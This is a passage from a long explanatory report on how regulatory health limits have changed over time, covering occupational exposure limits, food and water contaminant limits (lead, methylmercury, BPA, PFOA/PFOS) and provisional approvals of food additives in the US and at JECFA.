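ACGIH then revised its documentation to cite only published studies. In a follow-up article, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) objected that ACGIH had removed references to company data without reviewing the limits that depended on that data. For 85% of the substances whose documentation ACGIH revised in 1991, nobody had examined the limit itself in the previous five years.

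The committee now works under different rules. ACGIH's *Operations Manual TLV CS* (2021) calls for peer-reviewed evidence where possible and a balanced, clearly defined process. Arnold and Illies, in *The TLV Journey*, write that the committee does not consider whether a limit is technically or economically feasible, and that it has cut some limits a hundredfold. However, *ACGIH Threshold Limit Values® (TLV®s) established from 2008-2018 lack consistency and transparency* examined 145 limits and found that none came with enough data for outsiders to analyze it independently.

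### Falling exposures

The histories of the two lists matter less if workers' exposures changed independently of them. Of about 700 sets of workplace measurements published over 30 years, covering many industries and countries, 78% showed exposure falling and 22% showed it rising. Where exposure fell, the median rate was about 8% a year, enough to halve it in a little over eight years. Half of the declines were between 4% and 14% a year.

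In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Long-Term Trends in Occupational Exposure*, Symanski, Kupper and colleagues (1998) tested whether the rate at which exposures fell was related to industry, contaminant type, sampling method, and the number of times ACGIH had cut its limit during the period. Together, these factors accounted for 78% of the variation in the data from before 1972, but only 4% in the data collected entirely after 1972.

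The number of limit cuts therefore cannot explain why some exposures fell faster than others after 1972. The number of cuts may have mattered earlier, but the combined figure does not separate its effect from those of other factors. Changes in limits did seem to affect whether an exposure rose or fell. The data come from workplaces that someone chose to measure repeatedly, which were probably better run than average.

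Lower limits could have caused lower exposures, or the reverse. Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011), in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*, write that large American companies usually lowered exposures to match the changes they expected in ACGIH's or OSHA's limits. Roach and Rappaport's findings suggest that ACGIH also lowered its limits to match exposures that had already fallen. Both could be true if well-equipped factories reduced exposures first, ACGIH then lowered its limits, and the other factories followed.

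Later European data are consistent with a broad decline in exposure, though such declines can stall. Exposure to wood dust in six countries fell by almost 8% a year, mostly between 1987 and 2007, which *Development of a quantitative North and Central European job exposure matrix* attributes to better technology and legislation. In Sweden, however, exposure to silica dust and welding fumes fell mostly before 1990 and improved little afterwards, according to *Time trends in occupational exposure to chemicals in Sweden*.

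### The lists in 2026

Most of the limits OSHA adopted in 1971 are still in force. Since 2000 it has set new ones for only three substances: hexavalent chromium in 2006, silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017. OSHA acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated and inadequate, and its *Permissible Exposure Limits* lists ACGIH's values next to OSHA's for employers who want better guidance. Employers can follow the stricter values, but OSHA generally cannot fine them for failing to do so.

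When OSHA has completed a new rule, feasibility has often determined how far the limit fell. OSHA found that significant risk remained at its silica limit of 0.05 mg/m³, but considered this the lowest level most operations could reasonably achieve (*Exposure to Quartz in Finnish Workplaces Declined during the First Six Years*). ACGIH recommends a limit half as high. OSHA's asbestos limit of 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre carries an estimated lifetime risk of 3.4 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers (*Occupational exposure to asbestos in the steel industry (1972–2006)*).

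In July 2025 OSHA proposed relaxing its rules on which respirators employers must provide for benzene, lead and several other substances. The proposals would leave the exposure limits unchanged, so someone who compared only the limits over time would miss the loosening.

The EU has been tightening its limits for carcinogens through a series of directives since 2017. Its asbestos limit fell to 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre in December 2025, a tenth of the American limit. Lower limits for benzene, lead and beryllium took effect between April and July 2026. European legislators also consider cost and feasibility, but they can pass a new limit without persuading a court that the old one leaves a significant risk.

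## What happened to limits for contaminants in food and water?

Regulators often called their limits for food and water contaminants provisional, temporary or interim, and they revised many of them, tightening some and loosening others. JECFA, the United Nations' expert committee, tightened its limits for lead, methylmercury and cadmium, and partly reversed a cut for aluminium. The World Health Organization (WHO) raised its drinking-water values for uranium and boron but has kept the same provisional value for arsenic since 1993. The largest cuts were for bisphenol A in Europe and for PFOA and PFOS, two fluorinated chemicals, in the United States.

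### Weekly limits for metals

Metals get into food from soil, water, pipes and packaging, so regulators can't keep them out by refusing to approve them. JECFA instead sets a provisional tolerable weekly intake (PTWI) for each metal.

| Metal | Year | Limit per kg of body weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1972 | 50 micrograms a week, adults only | First limit |
| Lead | 1986 | 25 for infants and children | Lead builds up in infants at higher intakes |
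| Lead | 1993 | 25 for everyone | Children's limit extended to adults |
| Lead | 2010 | Withdrawn | Harm at the limit, with no sign of a threshold |
| Methylmercury | 1972 | 3.3 micrograms a week | Poisoned adults in Japan |
| Methylmercury | 2003 | 1.6 micrograms a week | Children exposed before birth |
| Cadmium | 1988 | 7 micrograms a week | Kidney damage |
| Cadmium | 2010 | 25 micrograms a month, or about 5.8 a week | More data on kidney damage |
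| Aluminium | 1988 | 7 milligrams a week | Animal studies |
| Aluminium | 2006 | 1 milligram a week | Harm to reproduction and the nervous system in animals |
| Aluminium | 2011 | 2 milligrams a week | A rat study with a clear no-effect level |

The first lead limit did not apply to infants and children, the people most at risk, as JECFA's *Lead (Evaluation of Health Risk to Infants and Children)* confirms. They had no limit of their own until 1986. In 1993 JECFA withdrew the adult limit and applied the children's limit to all ages.

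In 1999 the committee kept the limit at 25. According to JECFA's *Lead*, the committee concluded that the lead then found in food would have negligible effects on children's mental development. In 2010 JECFA estimated that intake at the limit would lower a child's IQ by at least three points and raise an adult's systolic blood pressure by about 3 mmHg. Both findings can be true, because typical food can contain much less lead than the limit allows, but the later analysis showed that the limit itself was not safe.

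The weekly limit of 25 micrograms for lead is about 3.6 a day. JECFA estimated that 1.9 a day was enough to lower children's IQ by three points on average, and that 0.3 a day lowered it by half a point. Average intakes among young children ranged from 0.03 to 9 micrograms a day in different surveys, so some diets were well over the old limit. JECFA found no threshold below which lead was harmless, so it withdrew the PTWI without replacing it. COT, the British government's advisory committee on toxicity, notes that the evidence came from people, which avoided the uncertainty of extrapolating from animals.

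Food standards for lead continued to tighten after its limit was withdrawn, although withdrawing a limit can leave regulators without a number to enforce. In 2014 Codex, the international food standards body, halved its maximum for lead in infant formula.

The cut for methylmercury, which people get mainly from fish, also followed studies of children. The 1972 limit came from adults with obvious poisoning. By 2003 researchers had followed children in the Faroe Islands and the Seychelles, whose mothers ate a lot of seafood, and tested their mental development. The Faroese study found harm and the Seychelles study did not. JECFA averaged the exposures it took from the two studies, which gave 14 milligrams of mercury per kilogram of the mother's hair. It estimated that a woman would reach this level by eating 1.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, then divided by 6.4 to allow for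 differences between women:

1.5 ÷ 6.4 × 7 ≈ 1.6 micrograms a week

In 2006 JECFA added that most adults could take in about twice this amount without risk to the nervous system, but that women of childbearing age should not. This loosened the limit for part of the population without changing the number.

The cadmium limit changed much less, falling by about a sixth. Cadmium stays in the kidneys for decades, with a half-life of about 15 years, so JECFA relied on data from people aged 50 and over. It looked for the level of cadmium in urine above which signs of kidney damage rose steeply, then estimated how much cadmium people would have to eat to reach that level. JECFA set the new limit by the month because one day's food has almost no effect on the total in the body. A year earlier, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had used much the same studies to set a limit of 2.5 micrograms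 a week, less than half of JECFA's. The agencies differed mainly in how they allowed for variation between people.

Aluminium is the clearest example of a limit rising because of a better study. In 2006 most of the available experiments had found harm even at the lowest dose tested, so JECFA had no reliable no-effect level. It started from a harmful dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram a day and divided by 300, which included an extra factor of three for the gaps in the data. By 2011 a new rat study had found no effect at 30 milligrams. JECFA started from this lower dose but divided by only 100:

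50 ÷ 300 × 7 ≈ 1 milligram a week  
30 ÷ 100 × 7 ≈ 2 milligrams a week

The limit doubled because JECFA no longer needed the extra factor. But it was still less than a third of the 1988 limit.

### Water limits that rose

WHO publishes guideline values for drinking water, which governments can adopt or adapt. For a chemical with a threshold, it usually starts from a tolerable daily intake and reserves only a share of it for water, because people also take in the chemical from food and air:

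water value = tolerable intake × body weight × share for water ÷ litres drunk a day

The values for uranium, which can damage the kidneys, assume a person who weighs 60 kg and drinks two litres a day.

| Year | Tolerable intake (micrograms per kg a day) | Share for water | WHO value (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.6 | 10% | 2 |
| 2004 | 0.6 | 80% | 15 |
| 2011 | 1 | 100% | 30 |

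Most of this fifteenfold rise came between 1998 and 2004, when WHO kept its estimate of a tolerable uranium intake but allotted a much larger share of it to water, because people get little uranium from other sources. Only the later rise depended on new health evidence, including a study that found no clear kidney damage in Finns who had drunk from wells with high natural uranium.

Boron followed a similar course. WHO's guideline value for drinking water was 0.3 milligrams per litre in 1993, 0.5 in 1998 and 2.4 from 2009. The tolerable intake barely changed after 1998, from 0.16 to 0.17 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but the share of it allotted to water rose from 10% to 40%. Countries that rely on desalinated seawater had an interest in a higher value, because removing boron is expensive. But the evidence that food supplies less boron than WHO had assumed is a good reason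 in itself to allot more to water.

Strictly, most of these increases count as erosion, because new evidence about the hazard does not explain them. But WHO had learned more about where the intake came from and was not accepting a higher total.

### Why arsenic is still provisional

WHO also calls a value provisional when it knows that a lower one would be safer but thinks laboratories could not measure it reliably or waterworks could not achieve it. Arsenic in drinking water causes cancers of the skin, lung and bladder. WHO cut its value from 200 micrograms per litre to 50 in 1963, and to a provisional 10 in 1993. It estimated that water containing 10 micrograms per litre carried a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 6 in 10,000. Limiting the risk to 1 in 100,000, as WHO often does for chemicals that cause cancer, would have required a value of about 0.17 micrograms per litre, far below what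 most laboratories could measure.

The health evidence has since become stronger. In 2010 JECFA withdrew its provisional tolerable weekly intake for arsenic because the limit was too close to intakes that increased lung cancer. WHO reviewed its water value and kept it at 10 µg/L, again because arsenic is difficult to measure and remove at lower concentrations. Denmark and New Jersey have set limits of 5 µg/L, so a lower figure is practical in some places. Bangladesh, where millions of people drink from contaminated wells, has kept its standard at 50 µg/L.

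WHO's value for lead in water has a similar basis. WHO had derived the value of 10 micrograms per litre from a PTWI. When JECFA withdrew that PTWI, WHO kept the value but relabelled it provisional. Earlier, in 1971, WHO had raised the value from 50 to 100 micrograms per litre, partly because countries with lead pipes found 50 hard to meet. WHO reversed this erosion in 1984.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard plastics and the resins that line many food cans, and small amounts leak into food. European scientific advisers have loosened its limit once and tightened it twice.

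| Year | Limit (micrograms per kg a day) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 | Temporary |
| 2006 | 50 | Full |
| 2015 | 4 | Temporary |
| 2023 | 0.0002 | Full |

The 2002 limit was the no-effect level in rats, 5 milligrams per kilogram a day, divided by 500. In 2006 EFSA had a new study in mice and thought the data complete enough to divide by the usual 100, so the limit rose fivefold.

By 2015 EFSA was less confident. It took a dose linked to kidney changes in mice, which it estimated was equivalent to 609 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day in people, and divided it by 150. The divisor included an extra factor of six because EFSA was uncertain about BPA's effects on the breast, brain, reproductive system and immune system. EFSA made the limit temporary while it waited for a large rat study by US government scientists.

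That study appeared in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration said the results supported its view that authorised uses were safe, but some of the university scientists who examined animals from the same project reported effects at the lowest dose.

EFSA based its 2023 limit on a different experiment, in which researchers gave BPA to pregnant mice and counted a type of immune cell, called Th17, in their offspring. These cells help to drive inflammation. EFSA estimated that a human dose of 8.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram a day would correspond to a 40% increase in the cells, and divided by 50:

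8.2 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.2 nanograms, or 0.0002 micrograms

The starting dose was about 74,000 times lower than in 2015. A smaller uncertainty factor offset part of this drop, so the limit fell 20,000-fold after rounding. EFSA's 2021 draft had proposed an even lower limit of 0.04 nanograms. Average consumers of every age were taking in hundreds of times the final limit.

The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) formally disagreed with EFSA, objecting that nobody had shown that the increase in Th17 cells caused disease in the mice or would do so in people. BfR also criticised how EFSA selected studies, and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, based on lower sperm counts in rats. EFSA replied that a change in Th17 cells could plausibly lead to allergic inflammation, and that it did not need to wait for proof of disease.

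BfR's limit for BPA is a thousand times higher than EFSA's but 20 times lower than the temporary limit from 2015, so both agencies agreed that the temporary limit had been too high. The difference between their limits matters because EFSA's 2015 estimates put the average adult's intake from food below BfR's limit but far above EFSA's. The European Commission followed EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food. Most of the ban took effect in July 2026.

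### PFOA and PFOS

Manufacturers used PFOA and PFOS in non-stick coatings, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. The chemicals hardly break down in the environment and stay in human blood for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states its limits for them in parts per trillion, or nanograms per litre of water.

| Year | Status | PFOA | PFOS | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
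| 2009 | Provisional advisory | 400 | 200 | Short-term effects in mice and monkeys |
| 2016 | Lifetime advisory | 70 | 70 | Effects on the young of mice and rats |
| 2022 | Interim advisory | 0.004 | 0.02 | Weaker response to vaccines in children |
| 2024 | Binding limit | 4 | 4 | Cancer, and the lowest level practical to enforce |

EPA issued the 2009 advisories in a hurry, after finding contaminated sewage sludge on farmland in Alabama, and they covered only short-term exposure. For PFOA, EPA took a dose that slightly enlarged the livers of mice and divided it by 2,430, mostly because people clear the chemical much more slowly than mice do. The 2016 advisories covered a lifetime of drinking the water, and the figure of 70 parts per trillion applied to PFOA and PFOS combined. Part of the cut therefore came from covering a longer exposure.

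EPA based its 2022 cut on studies of people. Children in the Faroe Islands with more PFOA and PFOS in their blood had produced fewer antibodies after routine vaccinations. EPA's interim advisory level for PFOA was 17,500 times lower than the one it replaced and far below what laboratories could detect, so a water company could not have shown that its water met the new level. Three months later, WHO published a draft that proposed a limit of 100 parts per trillion for each chemical, based partly on what water treatment could achieve.

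EPA's figures for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water were not binding on water companies before 2024. EPA listed the two chemicals as candidates for regulation in 2009 but did not decide to regulate them until 2021, according to its *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions* (2026). In April 2024 it set a health goal of zero for both, because they can cause cancer, and a binding limit of 4 parts per trillion for each. The PFOA limit is a thousand times higher than the 2022 interim advisory, but it strengthened protection because utilities must comply with it. EPA had also raised its estimate of a tolerable dose of PFOA to about 20 times the 2022 figure.

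The same rule set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three related chemicals, PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, and a combined limit for mixtures, which also covered a fourth, PFBS. EPA projected that the whole rule would eventually prevent 9,614 deaths and 29,858 illnesses, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Utilities had until April 2029 to comply.

### The American rule against weakening standards

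The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review each drinking-water standard at least every six years. Since 1996 it has also included what lawyers call an anti-backsliding clause, which requires that any revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons".

The clause helped to keep an interim limit for radium in place. In 1976 EPA set a limit of 5 picocuries per litre for two forms of radium combined. In 1991 it proposed raising this to 20 for each form, because it thought the risk was lower than it had previously estimated. It never adopted the proposal, and in 2000 it kept the limit of 5 because newer estimates of the risk were higher again. Waukesha, a Wisconsin city with naturally radioactive wells, sued. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted EPA's view that the clause barred any change that gave people less protection than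 the existing limit. The same court restated the rule in 2023, writing that revised regulations "may increase but not decrease health protections."

The court has also stopped EPA from withdrawing a decision at an earlier stage of regulation. EPA decided in 2011 to regulate perchlorate, then reversed that decision in 2020 based on newer evidence. In 2023 the court ruled that EPA had no power to do so.

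Such a clause prevents erosion, but it can also give regulators a reason to wait for better evidence or to set a laxer limit at first, because they cannot easily raise it later. Under this law, limits should therefore tighten or freeze more often than they loosen, even if new evidence is equally likely to show that a contaminant is more or less harmful than previously thought.

EPA is now testing how far the clause applies. In May 2025 it announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but delay them, and drop the other four standards. In September it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down those four. The court refused in January 2026 because the arguments were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", and in March it refused to put that part of the case on hold, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. On 18 May EPA itself proposed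 to delay the PFOA and PFOS limits and drop the other four.

EPA argues that it adopted the four standards illegally in 2024 because it proposed the limits and the decision to regulate the chemicals at the same time. It now reads the law as requiring a final decision first, with a separate round of public comment. EPA also argues that the clause protects only lawful standards, and that removing these would "maintain" protection anyway because utilities do not yet have to meet them.

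The second argument would greatly weaken the clause, because utilities usually get several years to comply with a new limit, and EPA could repeal any standard during that time without counting it as a loss of protection. *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead*, from the environmental campaign group NRDC, argues instead that the law does not let EPA repeal or weaken its existing standards.

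EPA says the proposal does not depend on any reassessment of the chemicals' health risks, so finalising it would be erosion even if the legal argument is correct. The effect may be modest where the chemicals occur together. EPA estimated that only three water systems would have to act because of PFHxS alone, while 212 others would also treat their water for PFOA or PFOS. The PFHxS limit of 10 was also looser than it looked, because EPA rounds PFHxS results to one significant figure and a system would not exceed the limit until its water reached 15. The quantified savings from dropping the PFHxS standard are about $11.6 million a year, against $6.7 million in lost benefits, but EPA lacked the data to include most of the effects of the other chemicals.

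EPA would keep the limit for PFOA and PFOS at 4 parts per trillion but let utilities apply for two more years to meet it, until April 2031. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) explains that many utilities need time to test their water, raise money and build treatment plants. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) uses the law's exemption provisions instead of revising the standard. Utilities with 12 parts per trillion or more would have to take interim measures during the extension, according to Jones Day's *EPA Proposes to Rescind Certain PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026). The extension would still loosen the rule, since people could drink water above the limit for longer.

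WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* reports that two utility associations wanted the court to send the rule back to EPA for correction but leave it in force in the meantime, because many of their members had already begun planning and testing treatment.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 18 September 2026. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA had not finalised either proposal by 21 November, so the deadline for PFOA and PFOS was still 2029 and the other four standards were still law.

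## What happened to provisional approvals of food additives?

Manufacturers use additives deliberately, so a regulator can refuse permission until it has seen the safety studies. But regulators have often given permission first and asked for missing studies afterwards. JECFA does this by setting a temporary ADI with a deadline. It raised the limits for sucralose, rosemary extract and erythrosine when it replaced their temporary ADIs with full ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies keep selling dozens of colours and a soft-drink ingredient while testing continued, and some permissions lasted decades.

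### How a temporary ADI works

A temporary ADI normally combines an extra uncertainty factor with a list of missing studies and a deadline. JECFA set one for monk fruit extract in June 2026. Rats in a 52-week study showed no harm at the highest dose, which supplied 2,144 mg of the main sweet compound per kilogram of body weight a day. JECFA divided this dose by 200 instead of the usual 100, which gave 10.7 mg/kg, and set the limit at 10 mg/kg.

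Companies have until the end of 2029 to submit a study of whether the offspring of animals treated with monk fruit extract can reproduce normally. JECFA wants the same kind of study by the same date for neohesperidin dihydrochalcone. Manufacturers have a reason to pay for the study because, if the results are reassuring, JECFA can drop the extra factor of two, which would raise the limit for monk fruit extract to about 20.

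When JECFA has no toxicity data, it may refuse to set any limit. In June 2003 it gave four extracts of annatto, a yellow-orange colouring, temporary ADIs of 0.4 to 7 mg/kg, but set none for two others because it had no data on their toxicity.

The sorbitan esters do not fit this pattern, because JECFA kept their ADI at 25 mg/kg when it made the limit temporary over possible chromosome damage. An extra factor of two would have cut the ADI to 12.5 mg/kg, about half the highest estimate of children's intake, 24 mg/kg. JECFA did not explain in its summary why it left the ADI unchanged, but it warned that the intake estimate may be too low because it had no figures for use in soft drinks, dried pasta and several other foods. Companies have until the end of 2027 to supply these figures and new chromosome tests.

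### From temporary to full

In 1988 JECFA set a temporary ADI of 3.5 mg/kg for sucralose, another sweetener. It asked for evidence on how people's bodies handle sucralose over long periods, whether it is safe for people with diabetes, whether it builds up in pregnant rats and their fetuses, and whether a possible breakdown product, 6-chlorofructose, is toxic. Two years later JECFA raised the limit to 15 mg/kg.

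Grant reports in *Trichlorogalactosucrose* that JECFA had still received no new data on how people absorb and break down sucralose, and that nobody had run the specific studies in people with diabetes. The committee relied instead on comparisons between species and on evidence that sucralose did not affect blood sugar or insulin.

The committee did review studies of the breakdown product, in which high doses paralysed the hind legs of mice and made male rats temporarily infertile. But 3 mg/kg had no effect on the rats' fertility, and the committee's worst-case estimate of human exposure was about 2,600 times lower than that dose.

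Dropping an extra safety factor of two would only have doubled the acceptable daily intake (ADI) for sucralose to 7 mg/kg. It rose to 15 mg/kg because JECFA also replaced a one-year dog study with a two-year rat study, which covered more of the animal's life. The rats had tolerated 1,500 mg/kg, and JECFA divided that by 100. The rise was close to erosion, since it depended more on rereading old evidence than on new findings. However, EFSA confirmed the same ADI when it reviewed sucralose again.

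In June 2025 JECFA raised the ADI for rosemary extract, which manufacturers use to stop fats going rancid, from 0.3 to 0.6 mg/kg, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FAO/WHO Experts Evaluate Safety of Several Food Additives During 100th JECFA Meeting* (2025). New reproductive studies had made an extra uncertainty factor unnecessary. The old limit came from a no-effect level of 64 mg/kg, and the two ADIs match that dose divided by 200 and by 100. A new study of rat pups also suggested that the 64 mg/kg figure was, if anything, cautious.

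Erythrosine, a cherry-red colour, had its limit cut three times before it rose.

| Year | ADI (mg/kg) | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.5 | Full | Earlier evaluation |
| 1984 | 1.25 | Temporary | Thyroid effects and tumours in rats |
| 1986 | 0.6 | Temporary | Studies of thyroid hormones |
| 1988 | 0.05 | Temporary | Human no-effect level, divided by 20 |
| 1990 | 0.1 | Full | The same human no-effect level, divided by 10 |

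In *Erythrosine*, Larsen describes the experiment that caused most of the concern. Of 69 male rats whose diet was 4% erythrosine, 15 developed benign thyroid tumours, compared with one of 69 undosed rats. JECFA came to think the dye caused tumours indirectly. It seemed to block the conversion of one thyroid hormone into another, so the body released more of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and constant stimulation could lead to tumours. If that was right, a dose too small to disturb the hormones should not cause tumours. People who took 60 mg a day (about 1 mg/kg) for two weeks had shown no change in thyroid function, so JECFA used that dose as its no-effect level.

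JECFA asked twice for studies relating the amount of dye people swallow to the amount they absorb, but by 1990 it had received no new information on absorption. A manufacturers' association had instead submitted two 60-day rat experiments that supported the hormonal explanation. JECFA then halved the uncertainty factor, which doubled the ADI. The final ADI was still a twenty-fifth of the 1974 figure.

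The limits for all three additives therefore rose at the last step, by a factor of two to about four, but erythrosine's limit fell greatly overall. Three cases cannot show how often temporary ADIs rise. They also leave out any additive that lost its ADI because the studies were bad or never arrived.

A slightly larger sample comes from June 2025 and June 2026, when JECFA considered nine additives that already had numerical limits. It raised the limit for rosemary extract and removed the numerical limit for ascorbyl palmitate, an antioxidant that the body quickly breaks down into vitamin C and a common fatty acid. It left the other seven limits at the same level but made the one for sorbitan esters temporary. This count excludes enzymes, six of which lost their acceptable daily intakes (ADIs) in 2025.

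An unchanged limit could still raise concerns. The ADI for adipates, a group of acidity regulators, dates from 1965. JECFA thought some people might exceed it and called for a new review of the toxicology.

### America's provisional colours

Before 1960, American companies could sell a food colour unless the FDA tested it and found it unsafe. The agency estimated that retesting all the colours in use could take 20 years. Congress therefore made manufacturers responsible for proving safety, and gave the 84 colours already on sale a provisional listing for two and a half years while manufacturers tested them. The FDA could extend a listing if testing was going ahead in good faith and the extension was consistent with public health.

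According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *McIlwain v. Hayes* (1982), the FDA extended the provisional listings in January 1963, and by February 1977 it had extended those of 23 colours another 12 to 16 times each. By then, only 32 of the original 84 colours had left the provisional list, 20 because the FDA had permanently approved them and 12 because it had found them unsafe.

Part of the delay came from stricter testing. In 1971 the FDA asked for studies of birth defects and reproduction. In 1976 it decided that long-term studies done in the 1960s on 31 colours no longer met scientific standards, although none had found harm at normal levels of use. It ordered new studies, with a deadline of January 1981, and said this should "close the books". In 1981 it postponed the deadlines for the 23 colours again, some of them until September 1984. The FDA had raised the required doses partway through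 testing, there were too few laboratories and pathologists, and supplies of some colours had run short.

Consumer groups sued and lost by two votes to one. Judge Robert Bork wrote for the majority that the law set no limit on the number of extensions. He thought many of the colours, perhaps all, would have won permanent approval under the testing standards of the 1960s. Judge Abner Mikva wrote in dissent that Congress had changed the law to avoid a 20-year wait, and that 22 years had now passed. He also cited a preliminary government study that found one of the colours, Red No. 9, to be carcinogenic.

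Bork's argument is a fair defence of some extensions, since the standard of proof had risen. But companies kept selling the colours in the meantime, including those that later proved unsafe. Red No. 2 had been under suspicion for 15 years, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Food Additives* (1977), a review by Congress's auditors. The FDA ended its listing in 1976.

Congress had set a firmer deadline in a 1962 law on medicines. The law gave manufacturers two years to prove that existing drugs worked and did not allow the FDA to extend the deadline. When the agency tried to let companies keep selling unproven drugs after that, a court ruled that this was illegal.

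The extensions for colours continued after the 1982 ruling, sometimes for only two months. After one such extension, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the FDA in December 1984 to ban 10 of the colours, the trade journal Pink Sheet reported. The next September, the FDA's *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985) put off the decision on nine of the 11 remaining colours.

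In 1982 the FDA told the court that no data suggested a problem with any of the 23 colours, but long-term tests of six of them later found more tumours in treated animals. The agency argued that it could still extend the listings because nothing required an immediate stop to the colours' use, and it set up a scientific panel to review the results.

A law called the Delaney Clause forbids the FDA from approving a colour that causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA argued that it could make an exception when the risk was trivial, and in June 1986 announced that it would approve five of the disputed colours, according to the trade publisher Citeline. But in 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the clause allowed no such exception.

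The provisional list itself has outlasted these disputes. It was still in the federal regulations in the version FindLaw carried in 2026.

### Red No. 3

In 1960 the FDA provisionally listed erythrosine, called Red No. 3 in the US, for use in food, medicines and cosmetics. In 1969 it permanently approved the dye for food and medicines taken by mouth, but its use in cosmetics remained provisional.

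In 1990 the FDA declined to extend the provisional listing of Red No. 3, citing thyroid tumours in rats. This ended the dye's use in cosmetics, such as lipstick, and in medicines applied to the skin. Its permanent approval for food stayed in force because the FDA would have had to repeal it separately, so American companies could still use the dye in sweets.

In 2023 the FDA began considering a petition from the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups to end the dye's remaining uses. It granted the petition in an order published in the Federal Register (2025). Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, so it is still legal in American food in December 2026. Makers of swallowed medicines have until January 2028.

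The FDA wrote that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard, but that the Delaney Clause required it to revoke the approval. It considered the tumours in male rats of limited relevance to people, because rats are much more sensitive to this kind of hormonal disturbance and tests in female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had not found cancer. The rat studies behind the decision were published in a journal in 1987. The revocation therefore tightened the rules more because of an old law and a new petition than because of new evidence of harm.

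The order appears to contain an error that makes the dye look safer than it may be. The FDA estimated the highest intake at 0.25 mg/kg a day and wrote that this was below JECFA's 2018 ADI of 6 mg/kg. But JECFA kept its ADI at 0.1 mg/kg in 2018, according to a copy of its database entry on the ingredient site Root by Menda. The FDA may have mistaken a daily total for an amount per kilogram, since 0.1 mg/kg comes to 6 mg a day for a person weighing 60 kg. The FDA's highest estimate was two and a half times JECFA's limit. That intake is not necessarily harmful, since it is a quarter of the dose that had no effect on the thyroid in people. But the comparison with JECFA's limit does not support the FDA's statement that the dye met the ordinary safety standard.

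### Brominated vegetable oil

Soft-drink makers began using brominated vegetable oil in the 1920s to stop citrus flavourings from separating. The FDA considered it safe until 1970, when toxicity studies raised concerns about the roughly 150 parts per million used in drinks. An industry association asked permission to use a tenth as much, and the FDA allowed 15 parts per million for three years while longer studies went ahead (FDA, *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food*, 2024).

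In 1974 the agency made the interim approval indefinite. It did not review all the evidence again until 2014, when it found no sign of a threat to health at the permitted level but judged that many of the studies could not establish a safe level of long-term use. Some had poor designs or badly chosen doses, and some contradicted each other.

Government scientists then ran their own study, feeding the oil to rats for 90 days at doses closer to what people consume than those in many earlier studies. Male rats showed thyroid changes at every dose, and females at the highest. Bromine built up in the animals' fat, heart and liver, and the FDA estimated that some of it could remain for up to 587 days after they stopped eating the oil. The agency could not find a safe level and revoked the approval in 2024, giving companies another year to comply.

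By then the FDA's proposal faced little opposition. It received more than 40 comments, all in favour. The EU and Japan did not allow the oil in drinks, so manufacturers already had substitutes, and some had stopped using it in the United States. The FDA estimated that reformulating and relabelling the remaining drinks would cost between $6.6 million and $16.6 million in the first year.

The provisional approval initially cut the limit from 150 parts per million to 15, then did not change for half a century. The experiments that led to its end lasted only 90 days, and the 2022 results confirmed earlier reports of thyroid damage and bromine build-up, so the FDA could probably have resolved the question much sooner.

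### Europe's review of older additives

The EU reopens old approvals without waiting for a petition. EFSA must re-evaluate every additive that the EU authorised before 20 January 2009, including those with full ADIs. It has confirmed that sucralose is safe in its current uses, but could not confirm that it would be safe to extend them. The EU banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring, from food in 2022 after EFSA could no longer rule out that it damages DNA.

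The titanium dioxide decision differs from the FDA's handling of brominated vegetable oil. In 2014 the FDA also found that it could not establish a safe level, but it kept the approval for another ten years while it looked for evidence of harm. The comparison is not exact, because EFSA had a more specific concern about titanium dioxide than the FDA then had about the oil.

### Who had to produce the studies?

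Manufacturers had to supply the evidence for both JECFA's temporary ADIs and America's provisional colours. For example, Tate & Lyle submitted the new sucralose studies, and a manufacturers' association submitted those on erythrosine. Making industry responsible for testing was therefore not enough to settle a question quickly.

The consequences of delay mattered more. A temporary ADI is usually lower than the limit a company could expect after a reassuring study, so finishing the study may let the company sell more. If the study never arrives, JECFA can withdraw the ADI. An American company with a provisionally listed colour, by contrast, could already sell it, and a late study usually led to another extension. A good result would make the approval permanent, but a bad one could end sales.

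Companies had even less reason to hurry with brominated vegetable oil, because after 1974 its interim approval had no end date. The oil could stay on the market without a favourable study, and the government eventually had to pay for the research that led to its removal.

Sucralose was a new sweetener whose maker needed approval to build a market, while the American colours had been in use for years and food companies already depended on them. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from the products rather than the rules. JECFA also has less direct power than the FDA, because national governments decide what companies may sell. It granted full ADIs to sucralose and erythrosine without all the studies it had requested.

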